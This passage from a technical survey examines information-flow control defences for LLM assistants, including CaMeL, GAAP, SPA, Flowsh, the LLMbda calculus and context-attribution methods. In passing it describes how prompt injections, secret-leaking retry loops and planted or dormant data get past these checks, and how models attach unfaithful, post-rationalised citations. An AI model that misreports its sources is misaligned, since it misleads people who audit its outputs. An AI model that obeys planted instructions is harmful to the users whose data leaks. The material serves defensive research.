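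But the interpreter's tracking has gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that a version of Fenton's program defeats it, because CaMeL labels a variable only in the branch that runs. The loop that retries failed programs can also leak information, because it runs outside the interpreter. Whether a check blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, and if the loop starts again without a label, a malicious program can extract that secret one bit at a time. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's restricted form of Python still has features, such as exceptions, that make programs hard to analyse, and recommends a smaller language designed for security.

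Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's. Garby and colleagues reran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found a much larger drop. With two models, it completed 32 and 34 of 48 runs without its policy checks, but only 18 with them. Banking may be an unusually hard case, since many of its tasks require the agent to read a file or a bill and then make the payment it specifies.

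### Asking before private data leaves

CaMeL relies on its planning model not to write a malicious program. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, which is designed to protect private data even if the model, its provider or the user's prompt is compromised. The user's private details stay in a database outside the model, and the model writes Python code that refers to them by names such as "date of birth". Before running the code, GAAP analyses which private data could reach each outside call.

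GAAP then compares each possible disclosure with a permission database. Each entry specifies a type of data, an outside party, and whether that party may receive the data. The database is a permission graph with arrows from types of data to recipients, and the user builds it gradually. If no entry covers a disclosure, GAAP pauses and asks the user, for example, whether the contents of a certain file may go to a certain email address. It saves the answer unless the user permits the disclosure only once.

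GAAP also treats the company that runs the model as an outside party, so if the model must read a file before deciding what to do next, GAAP needs the user's permission to show it the file. The model can then write another program, whose output inherits the labels of what the model read. This lets GAAP follow instructions that the user has left in a file, unlike a system that writes only one program in advance.

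A disclosure history extends the tracking beyond a single task. Suppose Ben lets GAAP send his passport number to an airline, and a month later the assistant downloads a booking confirmation from the airline. GAAP treats the confirmation as possibly containing the number, and checks for permission to share the number before sending the confirmation to anyone else. By default, GAAP treats any data a service has received as data the service may return. People can write annotations that rule out particular cases, such as an airline returning a password, but a wrong annotation would remove a label that should have stayed. The history also excludes anything Ben uploaded without using GAAP, although GAAP still labels the downloaded text with the service it came from.

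Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP with GPT-5 on 20 tasks and three attacks designed to make the agent disclose a Social Security or phone number. No attack succeeded against GAAP. One attack was meant to make the agent put the Social Security number where the phone number belonged. Two other defences, which relied on a model's judgement, missed it in every task where it was possible. GAAP completed 76% of ordinary tasks, compared with 81% for an unprotected agent, and took 13% longer. On AgentDojo, GAAP completed 65% of tasks, compared with 80% for the unprotected agent.

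The user answered 39 permission requests over the 20 tasks, compared with 58 when GAAP didn't keep the answers between tasks. This difference should grow as people repeat tasks. GAAP gives no guarantee for private data typed into the prompt, and it doesn't stop a prompt injection that changes the agent's actions without disclosing anything. The paper describes the analysis as following data from where the program reads it to the inputs of each outside call, so a builder should test whether it also catches a program that sends a fixed message only when a secret is true.

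### Checking the whole plan

SPA, the system of Girrens and Wang, checks both branches of an assistant's plan in advance, as a compiler does with Fenton's program. Its planning model writes one complete plan for each request in a small language with six kinds of step:

- retrieve a stored result
- call a tool
- question a quarantined model
- show something to the user
- choose between two branches
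- repeat steps for each item in a list

The software works out the label of every value before any tool runs. A step inside a branch also takes the label of the condition, whichever branch runs. If any tool call would break the policy, the software rejects the whole plan. It doesn't give the planning model a reason or another attempt, so repeated rejections can't leak information to a malicious plan. If only the text for the user breaks the policy, the software replaces the part that breaks it with a marker and shows the rest.

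In the scheduling task, SPA would reject the invitation before reading Ben's appointments. This would leave no half-finished action to undo, but Ben would learn only that the request had failed. When FIDES blocks a call, it reports the block to its planning model, which can look for another way to help him.

SPA also stores each result for later requests, along with its label and a description that the planning model wrote before the plan ran. A later planning model receives the description, such as "details of the Acme invoice", but not the contents. If a new plan uses the invoice, the invoice keeps its original label. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker's bank account number enters the store on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice. The account number is still labeled untrusted, so the software can block the payment.

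With a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, label checks cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that SPA completed from 53% to 29%. On versions of the tasks that Girrens and Wang split into conversations of two to five requests, the checks cut completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. They reduced successful attacks from 0.4% to zero on single requests and from 0.3% to 0.2% on conversations. Writing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all of these attacks, so the experiment could show little further benefit from labels. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that it is a weak test of attacks that lie dormant in stored data.

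Most of the lost tasks used untrusted data in an action that required trusted data. A firm that wanted only to prevent disclosure could leave out the trust checks and might lose far fewer tasks, but it would have less protection against planted instructions.

### What the LLMbda calculus proves

None of these systems comes with a proof of noninterference for every program its model might write. Garby and colleagues developed a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, to provide one. A program in this language can send text to a model, run code that the model returns, make a temporary copy of a conversation, or clear it. Every value has a label, and the conversation's label combines the labels of all the messages sent in it. A programmer can use the language to write the isolation that FIDES builds into its design. For example, to read Ben's appointments, a program could copy the conversation,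 clear the copy, question the model there, and then return to the original.

The theorem extends the probabilistic noninterference of the classical theory to programs that may not finish. Take two runs that start from the same data except for a secret. Let μ(o) and ν(o) be the probabilities that an outsider sees result o in each run. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never produce a result. The theorem says that there is a third set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, such that

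μ(o) ≤ ω(o) and ν(o) ≤ ω(o) for every result o.

In the earlier example, where the assistant says yes to another hire in 70% of runs at the low salary and 40% at the high one, ω would have to be at least 0.7 for "yes" and 0.6 for "no". These add up to 1.3, so the program violates the condition. If both programs always finish, μ and ν each add up to 1, so the condition holds only if they are equal.

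When some runs do not finish, the two sets of results may differ by a limited amount. If the probabilities of not finishing are p and q, then

½ Σ |μ(o) − ν(o)| ≤ (p + q) / 2.

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, the difference is at most 0.2. If a label check stops a run, the run counts as unfinished, so the theorem allows the secret to affect whether the assistant gets stuck. Ben would then see an error message or get no reply, and could learn something about the secret from that, especially if he can ask repeatedly.

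Garby and colleagues checked the proof by computer in the Lean language, and the interpreter that calls the model is the same program that the theorems describe. The theorem covers code that the model writes during a run and makes no assumption that the model is honest. It does have conditions:

- The labels on the original data must be correct, and each tool must check what it sends out.
- All data sources and tools have to be part of the program. Garby and colleagues list the lack of a general model of outside tools as a limitation.
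- For the result to apply to the running interpreter, each reply must depend only on the conversation sent to the model, apart from chance. A provider that carried memory from one call to another would break this assumption.

The language lets a program relabel untrusted data as trusted, and Garby and colleagues prove that this cannot weaken the protection of secrets. They also used the language to build a banking agent, which tries each plan in a simulation first to keep restricted data from failed attempts out of the planning conversation. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 AgentDojo runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs, both on a task that told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified. With Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 36 runs when it could relabel data and 30 when it could not.

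### When a tool can do anything

These systems check a tool call using the information they have about the tool. A shell, through which an agent can run any command on a computer, is harder to check because one short command may start other programs that read hundreds of files. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents Flowsh, software that monitors what a command does instead of predicting it. Flowsh records every file the command opens and every server it contacts, and adds their labels to a single label for the command. It holds changes to files in a separate layer until the command has finished and passed the checks. It checks network requests before they leave, because nobody can take back data already sent to a server.

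Flowsh saves the final label with each file the command changed. If the assistant writes a summary of Ben's appointments to a file on Monday, the label still applies when another session opens the file on Tuesday. Flowsh tracks labels cautiously, so it treats opening a file as reading all of it. If the command opens one restricted file, everything it writes is restricted, including files it wrote before opening that one.

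Kim and colleagues ran 17 office tasks three times each with GPT-6.2 Sol. When a perfect approver answered every request, Flowsh completed 88% of runs and asked for approval 1.2 times per completed task. A permissive sandbox that sought approval for every call it could not guarantee completed 96% but asked 6.7 times per completed task. With no approver, Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks but completed only 59% of runs, including just 6 of the 27 that involved both untrusted and confidential data. In one failure, which closely resembled the scheduling task, the agent found a meeting date in an email that the invitees could not read, and asked the user to confirm the date instead of sending the invitation.

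### What each design hides and trusts

The designs differ in how much the planning model may read and in what a firm has to trust.

| Design | What the planning model sees | What has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Safe rule | Everything in the context | The labels and the software that checks them |
| FIDES | Text that does not restrict the conversation further, and the names of hidden values | The user's request, the model, the tool descriptions and the labels |
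| CaMeL | The user's request, but not the data that tools return | The request, the planning model, the interpreter and each tool's policy |
| GAAP | The request, names of private data, and results the user agrees to show it | The surrounding software, the tool annotations and the user's decisions |
| SPA | The request, the list of tools and descriptions of earlier results | The request, the labels and each tool's policy |
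| LLMbda calculus | Whatever the program puts in the conversation | The labels on data and the checks in tools |
| Flowsh | The results of commands, with their labels | The model, the agent's settings, and the user's computer outside the agent |

For every system in the table, someone has to label the original data correctly or, in GAAP's case, correctly describe what outside services may return. If the firm gives Ben's appointments the reader set {Ana, Ben, Chen}, all of these systems will let the invitation through, along with the reason he is away.

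### Dividing the work among agents

Another way to limit label creep is to divide a task among several agents, each with its own context. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much this helps, without using language models, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Each simulated task consisted of tool calls, some of which needed the results of others, and the simulation assigned the calls to agents at random. Some calls were sensitive. Once an agent had made a sensitive call or received restricted data, everything it did afterwards was restricted, and nothing could lift the restriction. The researchers measured lost utility as the share of tool calls that introduced or ran under the restricted label.

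The main experiment had 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each and five agents that could make calls. It compared patterns of connection, including a ring, a star with a coordinator in the middle, and a mesh in which every agent could reach every other directly. Networks with a higher density, meaning the fraction of possible direct links that exist, tended to lose less utility (the correlation was −0.96 across nine patterns). In a sparse network, data has to pass through other agents, and each of them becomes restricted.

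The figure is a Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings. It shows that denser networks almost always lost less, but not how much less. The differences were modest. With four sensitive calls, the star lost about 5 percentage points more than the best possible pattern for each task, and the ring lost about 3 points more. Nine patterns are also a small sample, and their order might change with real agents.

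Adding agents also reduced the loss, because each new context kept some work away from restricted data. But the number of links to monitor can grow quickly, from 10 in a mesh of five agents to 190 in a mesh of 20. Giving the sensitive tools to a few particular agents helped in every pattern, though it helped sparse networks less than it helped the best possible ones.

That last result may not apply directly to a shared assistant. Putting all the sensitive tools together made sense in the simulation because it had only two labels, restricted and unrestricted. At Ana's firm, an agent that handled both the salary and Ben's appointment would have an empty reader set and could not report to anyone. The firm should instead group tools whose data has the same readers, with one agent for personnel data and another for Ben's private calendar.

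Even the best pattern, which linked exactly the agents that needed each other's results, left many calls restricted. Gregory and colleagues conclude that structure alone cannot prevent the loss and that systems also need a safe way to loosen labels. In the scheduling task, for example, a separate agent can read Ben's appointments and choose a time, but that time still has to reach Ana and Chen.

### From one user to several

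FIDES, CaMeL, SPA and Flowsh were built mainly to stop prompt injection, and the same problem motivates the LLMbda calculus. GAAP focuses on disclosure but also assumes a single user. All of them assume that an attacker outside the conversation is trying to misuse an assistant that works for someone inside it. Several assumptions have to change when the assistant must also protect the people who share it from each other.

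FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted and public by default. In a shared assistant, Ben's private message needs the reader set {Ben}. The other users also cannot trust the message for every purpose, since Ben has no authority to change a salary or decide who may see it. GAAP likewise assumes that prompts contain nothing private, but people naturally explain why they are asking. Ben is likely to write, for example, that he can't meet on Thursday because he will be at the hospital.

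The assistant's replies also need to be checked. Costa and colleagues apply their policies to tool calls and treat a reply to the user as harmless, though they note that a builder can check replies as well. With one user, a reply returns data to its owner, but in the team channel it is the most likely place for a leak. SPA checks replies against a limit that the firm sets in advance, but in a shared assistant that limit would have to change with the audience. SPA also gives each tool one limit on the data it may receive. A messaging tool can reach either Ana or Ben, so the firm would need a separate limit for each recipient.

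Some exceptions that are reasonable for one user let data leak between several. In its tests, Flowsh allowed a network request if the recipient was entitled to the data or if nothing untrusted had influenced the request. The second condition assumes that a user who isn't under attack means to share what the assistant sends. But Ana's salary file is confidential and trusted, so an assistant that had read only trusted files could send it to Ben under this rule. Kim and colleagues note that a firm can remove the exception, though this would lead to more approval requests. Their low number of approval requests depends partly on the exception. All 15 runs that used confidential but trusted data succeeded without any approval requests.

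GAAP and Flowsh ask the user for approval, which works when the user owns the data. In a shared assistant, the data may belong to someone else, so the assistant has to ask the owner, as under Myers and Liskov's rule. If the owner is unavailable, the assistant has to wait or do the task without that data.

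## Working out where a piece of text came from

The isolation rule requires a list of the sources behind every piece of outgoing text, but a language model doesn't keep one. Giving the output the labels of everything in the context is safe but causes label creep. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to work out which inputs influenced the output, which they call attribution.

Suppose the planned salary is 72,000, and the assistant has the salary file, the client's price and the office calendar in its context. There are five ways it could come to write a sentence about pay.

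| Origin | What the assistant writes | Right reader set |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | "The planned salary is 72,000." | {Ana, Chen} |
| Paraphrased | "The new post pays six thousand a month." | {Ana, Chen} |
| Inferred from several facts | "The client's fee covers the new post with 8,000 to spare." | {Chen} |
| Drawn from training data | "Engineers at this level often earn 60,000 to 80,000." | {Ana, Ben, Chen} |
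| Invented | "The new engineer gets a signing bonus," though no document mentions one | {Ana, Ben, Chen} |

The last two reader sets are right only if no private text influenced what the model wrote. If the model chose its range because it had just read the salary of 72,000, the range needs the salary's reader set. If the firm fine-tuned the model on personnel files, "training data" may itself be private. The invented bonus discloses nothing, but it needs a separate mark to show that no source supports it, because Chen might otherwise put it in an offer letter.

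### Resemblance, cause and disclosure

An output can resemble a document that did not cause it. Ben might ask what an engineer earns, and an assistant with no access to the salary file might answer 72,000. The figure matches the file, but the assistant would have given the same answer whatever the file contained.

A piece of text can also depend on information it doesn't resemble. For example, a salary may determine whether the assistant reports room for one junior hire or two.

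A document can also cause an output that reveals nothing secret. If Chen asks which currency the firm pays in, the assistant may find the word "euros" in the salary file. Removing the file might change the answer, but changing a salary in it from 72,000 to 90,000 would not, so the answer doesn't reveal the salary.

Confidentiality depends on what the output reveals. Noninterference tests this, but most attribution methods measure something else. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) uses an existing distinction between corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution, which finds sources that affected it. To stop leaks, a builder needs to know which of these a tool measures and how far that is from measuring what the output reveals.

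### Matching text and asking for citations

Text matching needs the least computation. The software breaks each private document into short runs of words and numbers, stores them in an index, and looks for them in the output. It needs no extra model calls and reliably finds exact copies, but it would miss a rewording such as "six thousand a month". *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that for 46% of its questions about long PDF documents, the text of the answer appeared on none of the pages that contained the evidence. Short strings also cause false matches, since "72" could match a room number or a page reference.

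An entailment model, which judges whether one passage supports another, can recognise paraphrases, but it still measures resemblance. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) shows this with an experiment. Language models answered questions with retrieved passages, then answered them again after a fact, such as a date, had been replaced with a false one throughout the passages. A model that gave the false date had used the passages, and one that repeated the original date had relied on its training. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from training, depending on the model, and entailment models did no better than chance at identifying them. With one language model, the entailment model rated claims from training as better supported on average than claims from the passages, although the altered passages no longer contained the original fact.

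A builder can also ask the assistant to cite its sources, which takes only a few extra tokens. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) explains why a correct citation may still mislead. A citation is faithful only if the answer depended on the cited document. A model can write the answer first and then attach a document that seems to fit, which researchers call post-rationalisation. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Training search agents with rewards for correct answers did not reduce the rate. In the date-swapping experiment, the four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims that came from training, about the same rate as for other claims.

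*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) raises the possibility that a model picks citations by matching names in the question with names in a document. An assistant that worked this way could cite the calendar for a staffing recommendation that depended on the salary. For privacy, a missing citation is more dangerous than a wrong one, and an attacker can use a prompt injection to tell the model to omit the citation.

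### Removing inputs

A more direct way to measure influence is to remove a document and see whether the reply becomes less likely. Let R be the reply, Q the request, C the set of documents in the context, and dᵢ one of them. The leave-one-out score of dᵢ is

log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without dᵢ).

A document with a score of 0.7 makes the reply about twice as likely. According to *AttriBoT* (2024), scoring every document takes one pass through the model per document, plus one for the full context. A context of 200 documents therefore needs 201 passes, which can take far more computation than writing the reply did. ContextCite, a widely used alternative, removes random groups of passages and fits a linear formula that predicts the reply's probability from which passages remain.

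Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, note that such shortcuts come with no guarantee of accuracy for modern models. They developed an algorithm that does, provided the model meets a condition called stability. It requires the higher-order terms in a series expansion of the model's output to shrink quickly. The algorithm then estimates the leave-one-out score of every token with error proportional to ε, with 99% probability, using a number of model evaluations that grows as

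√log(1/ε) / ε.

For ε = 0.01 this is about 215, times a constant, regardless of context length. Removing tokens one at a time from a 10,000-token context would take 10,000 evaluations. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm of the same general kind can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their measurements on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, were consistent with stability, but a firm would have to check its own model.

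*TracLLM* (2025) tested how well removal methods identify passages that an attacker has planted in the context to produce a chosen output. On one set of long documents, ContextCite found 60% of the planted passages, and 72% of the passages it named were planted. Each case took nearly seven minutes. On a set of shorter question-answering tasks, both figures were 83% and each case took three minutes. ContextCite would help someone investigate an attack afterwards, but it missed 40% of the planted passages in the long documents, which makes it a poor basis for deciding what Ben may read.

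### When two documents hold the same secret

Removal fails badly when the context repeats a fact. Suppose the salary is in both the personnel file and a budget note, and the assistant quotes it in a draft for Ben. With illustrative numbers, the scores might be:

| Removed from the context | Fall in the draft's log-probability |
|---|---|
| Personnel file | 0.02 |
| Budget note | 0.02 |
| Both | 3.1 |

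Removing either document makes the draft about 2% less likely, because the model can still read the figure in the other. Removing both makes it about 22 times less likely, so the draft depends on the secret even though neither document was necessary. A tool that removes one document at a time and ignores scores below 0.5 flags neither document, and Ben gets the salary.

Testing pairs would catch this case but not one with three copies. Testing every possible group would cover any number of copies, but 20 documents form more than a million groups, compared with 190 pairs. The Shapley value instead averages a document's effect over every order in which the software could add the documents. Each copy here scores 1.55, well above the threshold. But the Shapley value divides the total among the copies, so ten equivalent copies would score only 0.31 each and fall below the threshold.

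Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens. They hid parts of long documents from four models and asked questions whose answers appeared in more than one place. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers hid only the officially marked location, but not when they hid every known copy. In a test sample from one benchmark, 19.5% of questions had a full copy of a required fact outside the marked location. Hiding the copies found by an automated search closed 78% of the gap between hiding the marked location and hiding every known copy, so searching for duplicates helps but misses some.

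Training can also give a model a copy of a text that remains when the text is removed from the context. Trinh and colleagues trained models on a set of cybersecurity documents, then gave them contexts in which half the passages came from that set and half were new. They adapted four attribution methods to judge which passages the models already knew. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the firm fine-tuned its assistant on the personnel file, removing the file from the context might barely change the assistant's answer, even if that answer disclosed the file's contents.

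Before sending a draft to Ben, the firm only needs to know whether the draft depends on anything he may not read, not which document supplied the salary. This avoids part of the problem, because the software can remove all such documents together and compare the draft's probability with and without them once. Both the personnel file and the budget note are removed if they are labeled correctly.

### Attention and gradient scores

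Other methods use the model's attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly it draws on each earlier token when it computes the next. A tool can add up the weights on a document's tokens with little extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention to trace an attacker's output back to the text that caused it. But *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports that earlier attention-based methods were accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. It proposes learning to use attention weights to predict the effect of removing a token. Even a perfect predictor of one-at-a-time removal would miss repeated secrets, because the model could still draw on another copy.

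Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if the numbers that represent an input token changed slightly. They take much more computation and memory than reading attention weights, but they can score every token without a separate run for each. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which firms that rent a model usually don't have.

Text the model writes before its reply can hide an earlier source. Suppose the assistant uses the salary to write "the remaining budget is 20,000" in its working notes, then tells Ben there is room for one junior hire. A tool that traces only one step back attributes the reply to the note and misses the salary. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) records how each generated token depends on all earlier ones, then adds up the influence that reaches the reply through intermediate text.

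### Choosing a threshold

All these methods produce scores, and someone has to choose the score above which the software blocks the text. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies disclose private data. A scoring tool might then perform as follows, again with invented numbers.

| Block if the score exceeds | Leaks missed, of 50 | Harmless replies blocked, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 700 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 190 |
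| 1.0 | 22 | 20 |

The lowest threshold would catch the repeated salary, whose scores were 0.02, but would also make the assistant almost useless. At the middle threshold, the software blocks 232 replies, only 42 of which are leaks. Staff who see that most blocks are mistaken will probably start overriding them.

The best signal Abbas and colleagues found for addressing this difficulty came from comparing the model's predictions at the exact token in question with and without the retrieved passages. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The signal averaged 0.79, while leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67. But claims from training were rare enough that acting on the signal did not improve the results.

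*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a monitor refuses forbidden access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

### Permissive label propagation

A system can use an imperfect attribution score safely if it never releases the text that it scored. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, use this idea to loosen labels. Their method has four steps:

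1. The model writes an answer y to the prompt x using all the documents C. The software works out the cautious label L by combining the labels of all the documents.
2. The software tries less restrictive labels. For each candidate L′, it keeps only the documents that L′ allows, written C|L′, and measures how much worse the model predicts y from them.
3. The application chooses one of the least restrictive labels that passed, and the model writes a new answer y′ from the reduced set of documents.
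4. The software discards y and returns y′ with the label L′.

A candidate passes the test in the second step if

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C|L′) ≤ λ,

where U is the negative of perplexity and λ is the loss the firm will tolerate. If a label passes, the software tries still less restrictive ones below it. If it fails, the software abandons that branch.

Suppose Chen asks what the new post will cost each month and when the next team meeting is. The search also returns the client's price, so the cautious reader set is {Chen}. With invented perplexities and λ = 0.2, the candidates are:

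| Candidate reader set | Documents kept | Perplexity of the first answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {Chen} | calendar, salary, price | 1.20 | starting point |
| {Ana, Chen} | calendar, salary | 1.25 | passes |
| {Ben, Chen} | calendar, price | 9.80 | fails |
| {Ana, Ben, Chen} | calendar | 10.10 | fails |

The assistant writes the answer again without the price, and Chen may now forward it to Ana. The method removes documents by label, so it removes two copies of the salary together if they have the same reader set.

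The guarantee comes entirely from regenerating the answer. Once the software has chosen L′, the new answer can depend only on documents that L′ allows, even if the influence estimate was wrong or an excluded document contained a prompt injection. A wrong estimate only makes the answer worse. The guarantee assumes that the original labels are correct, that the prompt contains nothing more restricted than L′ allows, and that the model did not learn the secret in training.

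It also leaves a small implicit flow. The software chooses L′ by examining an answer that the secret may have influenced, so the salary could affect whether Ben receives a reply, or which version he receives, much as in Fenton's program. Choosing the label before the model reads any restricted document would avoid this. Siddiqui and colleagues note that if the system knows the required label in advance, it can skip the search and retrieve only permitted documents. The context filter is therefore simpler for a live chat, where the audience is known. Their method is more useful for text whose readers are not yet known, such as an email someone may forward or an answer the software saves for reuse.

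Everything else about the method is an estimate. It finds all the least restrictive labels only if extra documents never make the first answer harder to predict, and with real models they sometimes do. A small worsening in perplexity also doesn't ensure that the second answer will be as good as the first.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 models from 2023. In one test, each question came with 14 documents of invented personal details, each with its own label, which made 16,384 combinations possible. The method found exactly the right labels for 86% of questions. Asking the model which documents it had used gave the right labels for 2% with the smaller model and 13% with the larger. On pairs of news articles, the smaller model found the less restrictive label in 57% of cases where one existed, but 23% of the labels it loosened omitted a source that the reference answer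 needed. In 20 agent conversations where a less restrictive label was possible, the two models found it 17 and 19 times.

These figures come partly from favourable conditions. The first two tests scored a reference answer instead of the model's own, and the best value of λ differed between datasets, so a firm would have to tune it. The amount of computation also depends on the labels. The software needs one comparison and perhaps a second answer if the only labels are "public" and "secret", but with many unrelated reader sets, the number of comparisons can double with each added document.

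### Geometric Information Flow

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures influence inside the model and proves a bound on it. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Geometric Information Flow, or GIF, considers the effect of adding small random noise U, with variance τ, to the embeddings of one stretch of input, such as the salary, while everything else stays fixed. The flow is the mutual information I(U; Y) between the noise and the next token the model writes, Y. It measures how much the token reveals about the noise, and is zero if the noise has no effect on the token.

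Calculating this exactly is impractical for a large model, so GIF uses a bound. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token. Let J describe how small changes in the input stretch alter the model's internal state, and let W be the matrix that turns this state into a score for each possible token. Then

F = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

M = Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J,

I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(Id + τM) + o(τ).

Here Id is the identity matrix, and o(τ) is an error that becomes negligible compared with τ as the noise shrinks. The main term is at most τ/2 times the trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries. The software can estimate the trace without building M by sending random vectors through the model and back. By the paper's formula, 38 vectors are enough to get within 50% of the true trace with 95% probability. Far fewer give a good ranking of the inputs, which is all that most of the experiments used.

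Štorek and colleagues checked the proof of the bound by computer in Lean. The bound guarantees that, for very small changes around one particular context, the exact score does not understate the flow to one output token. The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly to such changes. The random estimate adds a chance of error, and the Lean proof assumes, without proving it, an earlier result about that estimate's accuracy.

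The guarantee is much weaker than noninterference because it covers only very small changes to the input, and changing a salary from 60,000 to 90,000 is a larger change. A model that is almost certain to copy the next digit of the salary can also get a low score for copying it. If only two next tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and a small change in the input shifts their relative score by a factor a, then M = a²p(1 − p). For the same a, M is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5.

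GIF can still help with label creep. In one of the paper's examples, an agent turns a user's private notes into a public comment that includes a neighbour's name but not the home address. GIF gives the address a flow of zero, while an attention method attributes 9% of the output to the address. A system could use such scores to leave the address's label off the comment. But a zero score does not prove that the agent would have written the same comment about a different address.

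The experiments covered six open-weight models and three benchmarks. For each action, GIF ranked the input tokens by influence, and the researchers counted how many of the top tokens were part of an attack or contained private data. The table shows the average AUROC for telling violations from harmless runs, first with the top 5 tokens and then with the top 50.

| Benchmark | GIF | Simpler gradient score | Attention score |
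|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 0.75 to 0.91 | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| MSB (prompt injection) | 0.84 to 0.92 | 0.84 to 0.92 | 0.53 to 0.76 |
| AgentDAM (private data) | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.61 to 0.74 | 0.54 to 0.57 |

GIF was clearly better than attention but only slightly better than the simpler gradient score. It was also much worse at detecting disclosure than at detecting prompt injection. Even with 50 tokens, it ranked a harmless run above a disclosure about a quarter of the time. The researchers gave the scoring program exact labels for the private tokens, so a firm whose labels contain mistakes should expect lower accuracy.

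Štorek and colleagues also used GIF to pick the most influential passages, then had a language model decide from them whether to allow each action. This worked about as well as, or better than, showing the model the whole record. On the two prompt-injection benchmarks, showing it only one passage used roughly a third as many tokens. The theorem does not cover the final decision in this setup, because a model makes it.

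For firms without access to their model's internals, the paper tests calculating the scores on a small substitute model with 0.6 billion parameters. On AgentDojo, detection measures changed by less than one percentage point, even for a target model 200 times larger. However, the proof then bounds only the flow through the substitute. The test also involved prompt injection, so it does not show that a substitute would detect leaks of private data equally well.

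### Telling a leak from an invention

Suppose Ben says the assistant told him the new engineer will earn 72,000. The figure is correct, but round salaries are easy to guess, so a match with the file doesn't prove a leak. Asking the assistant where it got the figure isn't reliable either, because it may name a source it never used.

The firm should first look at the saved context for that reply. If it contained neither the salary nor anything derived from it, and the model never trained on the file, the assistant made up the figure or drew it from general knowledge. If the salary was there, the firm can adapt the substitution test of Abbas and colleagues. In a private copy of the session, it replaces 72,000 with 66,000 everywhere, changes "six thousand a month" to match, and runs the request 20 times with each version. The results might follow one of three patterns:

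| Original context | Changed context | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 72,000 in 18 runs | 66,000 in 17 runs | The assistant copied the salary from the context |
| 72,000 in 12 runs | 72,000 in 11 runs | The figure came from training or from a copy the firm missed |
| A different figure in most runs | A different figure in most runs | The assistant was probably guessing |

Even with the third pattern, the salary could still be raising or lowering the assistant's guesses. Detecting a small effect would take many more runs.

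The way the firm edits the context affects the result. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of their passages but not the titles, which roughly doubled the share of answers that seemed to come from training. Implausible replacements can also distort the result. One model kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when they moved it by 2 to 5 years, but in 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of the records for the largest model they tested, the reply included both values and a statement that the source looked wrong. An investigator should count such replies separately.

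The firm also has to be careful about what it tells Ben. If it confirms that the assistant leaked the salary, he learns that 72,000 is right, and if it says the assistant made that number up, he learns that the figure is probably wrong. The firm should give Ana the findings and give Ben the same reply in either case.

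## Keeping labels on memory across sessions

Tracing the sources of a reply afterwards is slow and often inconclusive. With memory, the software can avoid much of that work by saving each note with a record of what the model had read when the assistant wrote it. The software has this information because it assembled the context.

### What to record

Suppose Ben privately asks the assistant to move Thursday's design review, and it saves the note "Ben is away on Thursday morning for a medical appointment." The software should save five more things.

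| Field | Value for this note | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Ben | Shows who may loosen the label or delete the note |
| Subject | Ben | Shows whom the note is about, who may not be its owner |
| Reader set | {Ben} | Lets the software check the note against the current audience |
| Source | Ben's message on Monday, in a private chat | Lets the firm trace the note |
| Derivation | Every message, file and older note the model had in its context | Gives the restrictions on anything the model wrote |

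Ordinary software has to fill in these fields. In Liu's second system, the model may write the text of a memory but never its source or audience. The software copies source identifiers from the records it gave the model and refuses to save a memory if it can't tell who was present. Lin and colleagues add a version number and require a record that leads back through every intermediate summary to the original message. They also restrict who may see these records. Ben could learn something from a summary that lists "salary file" among its sources, even if he couldn't open the file.

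### Where the label is lost

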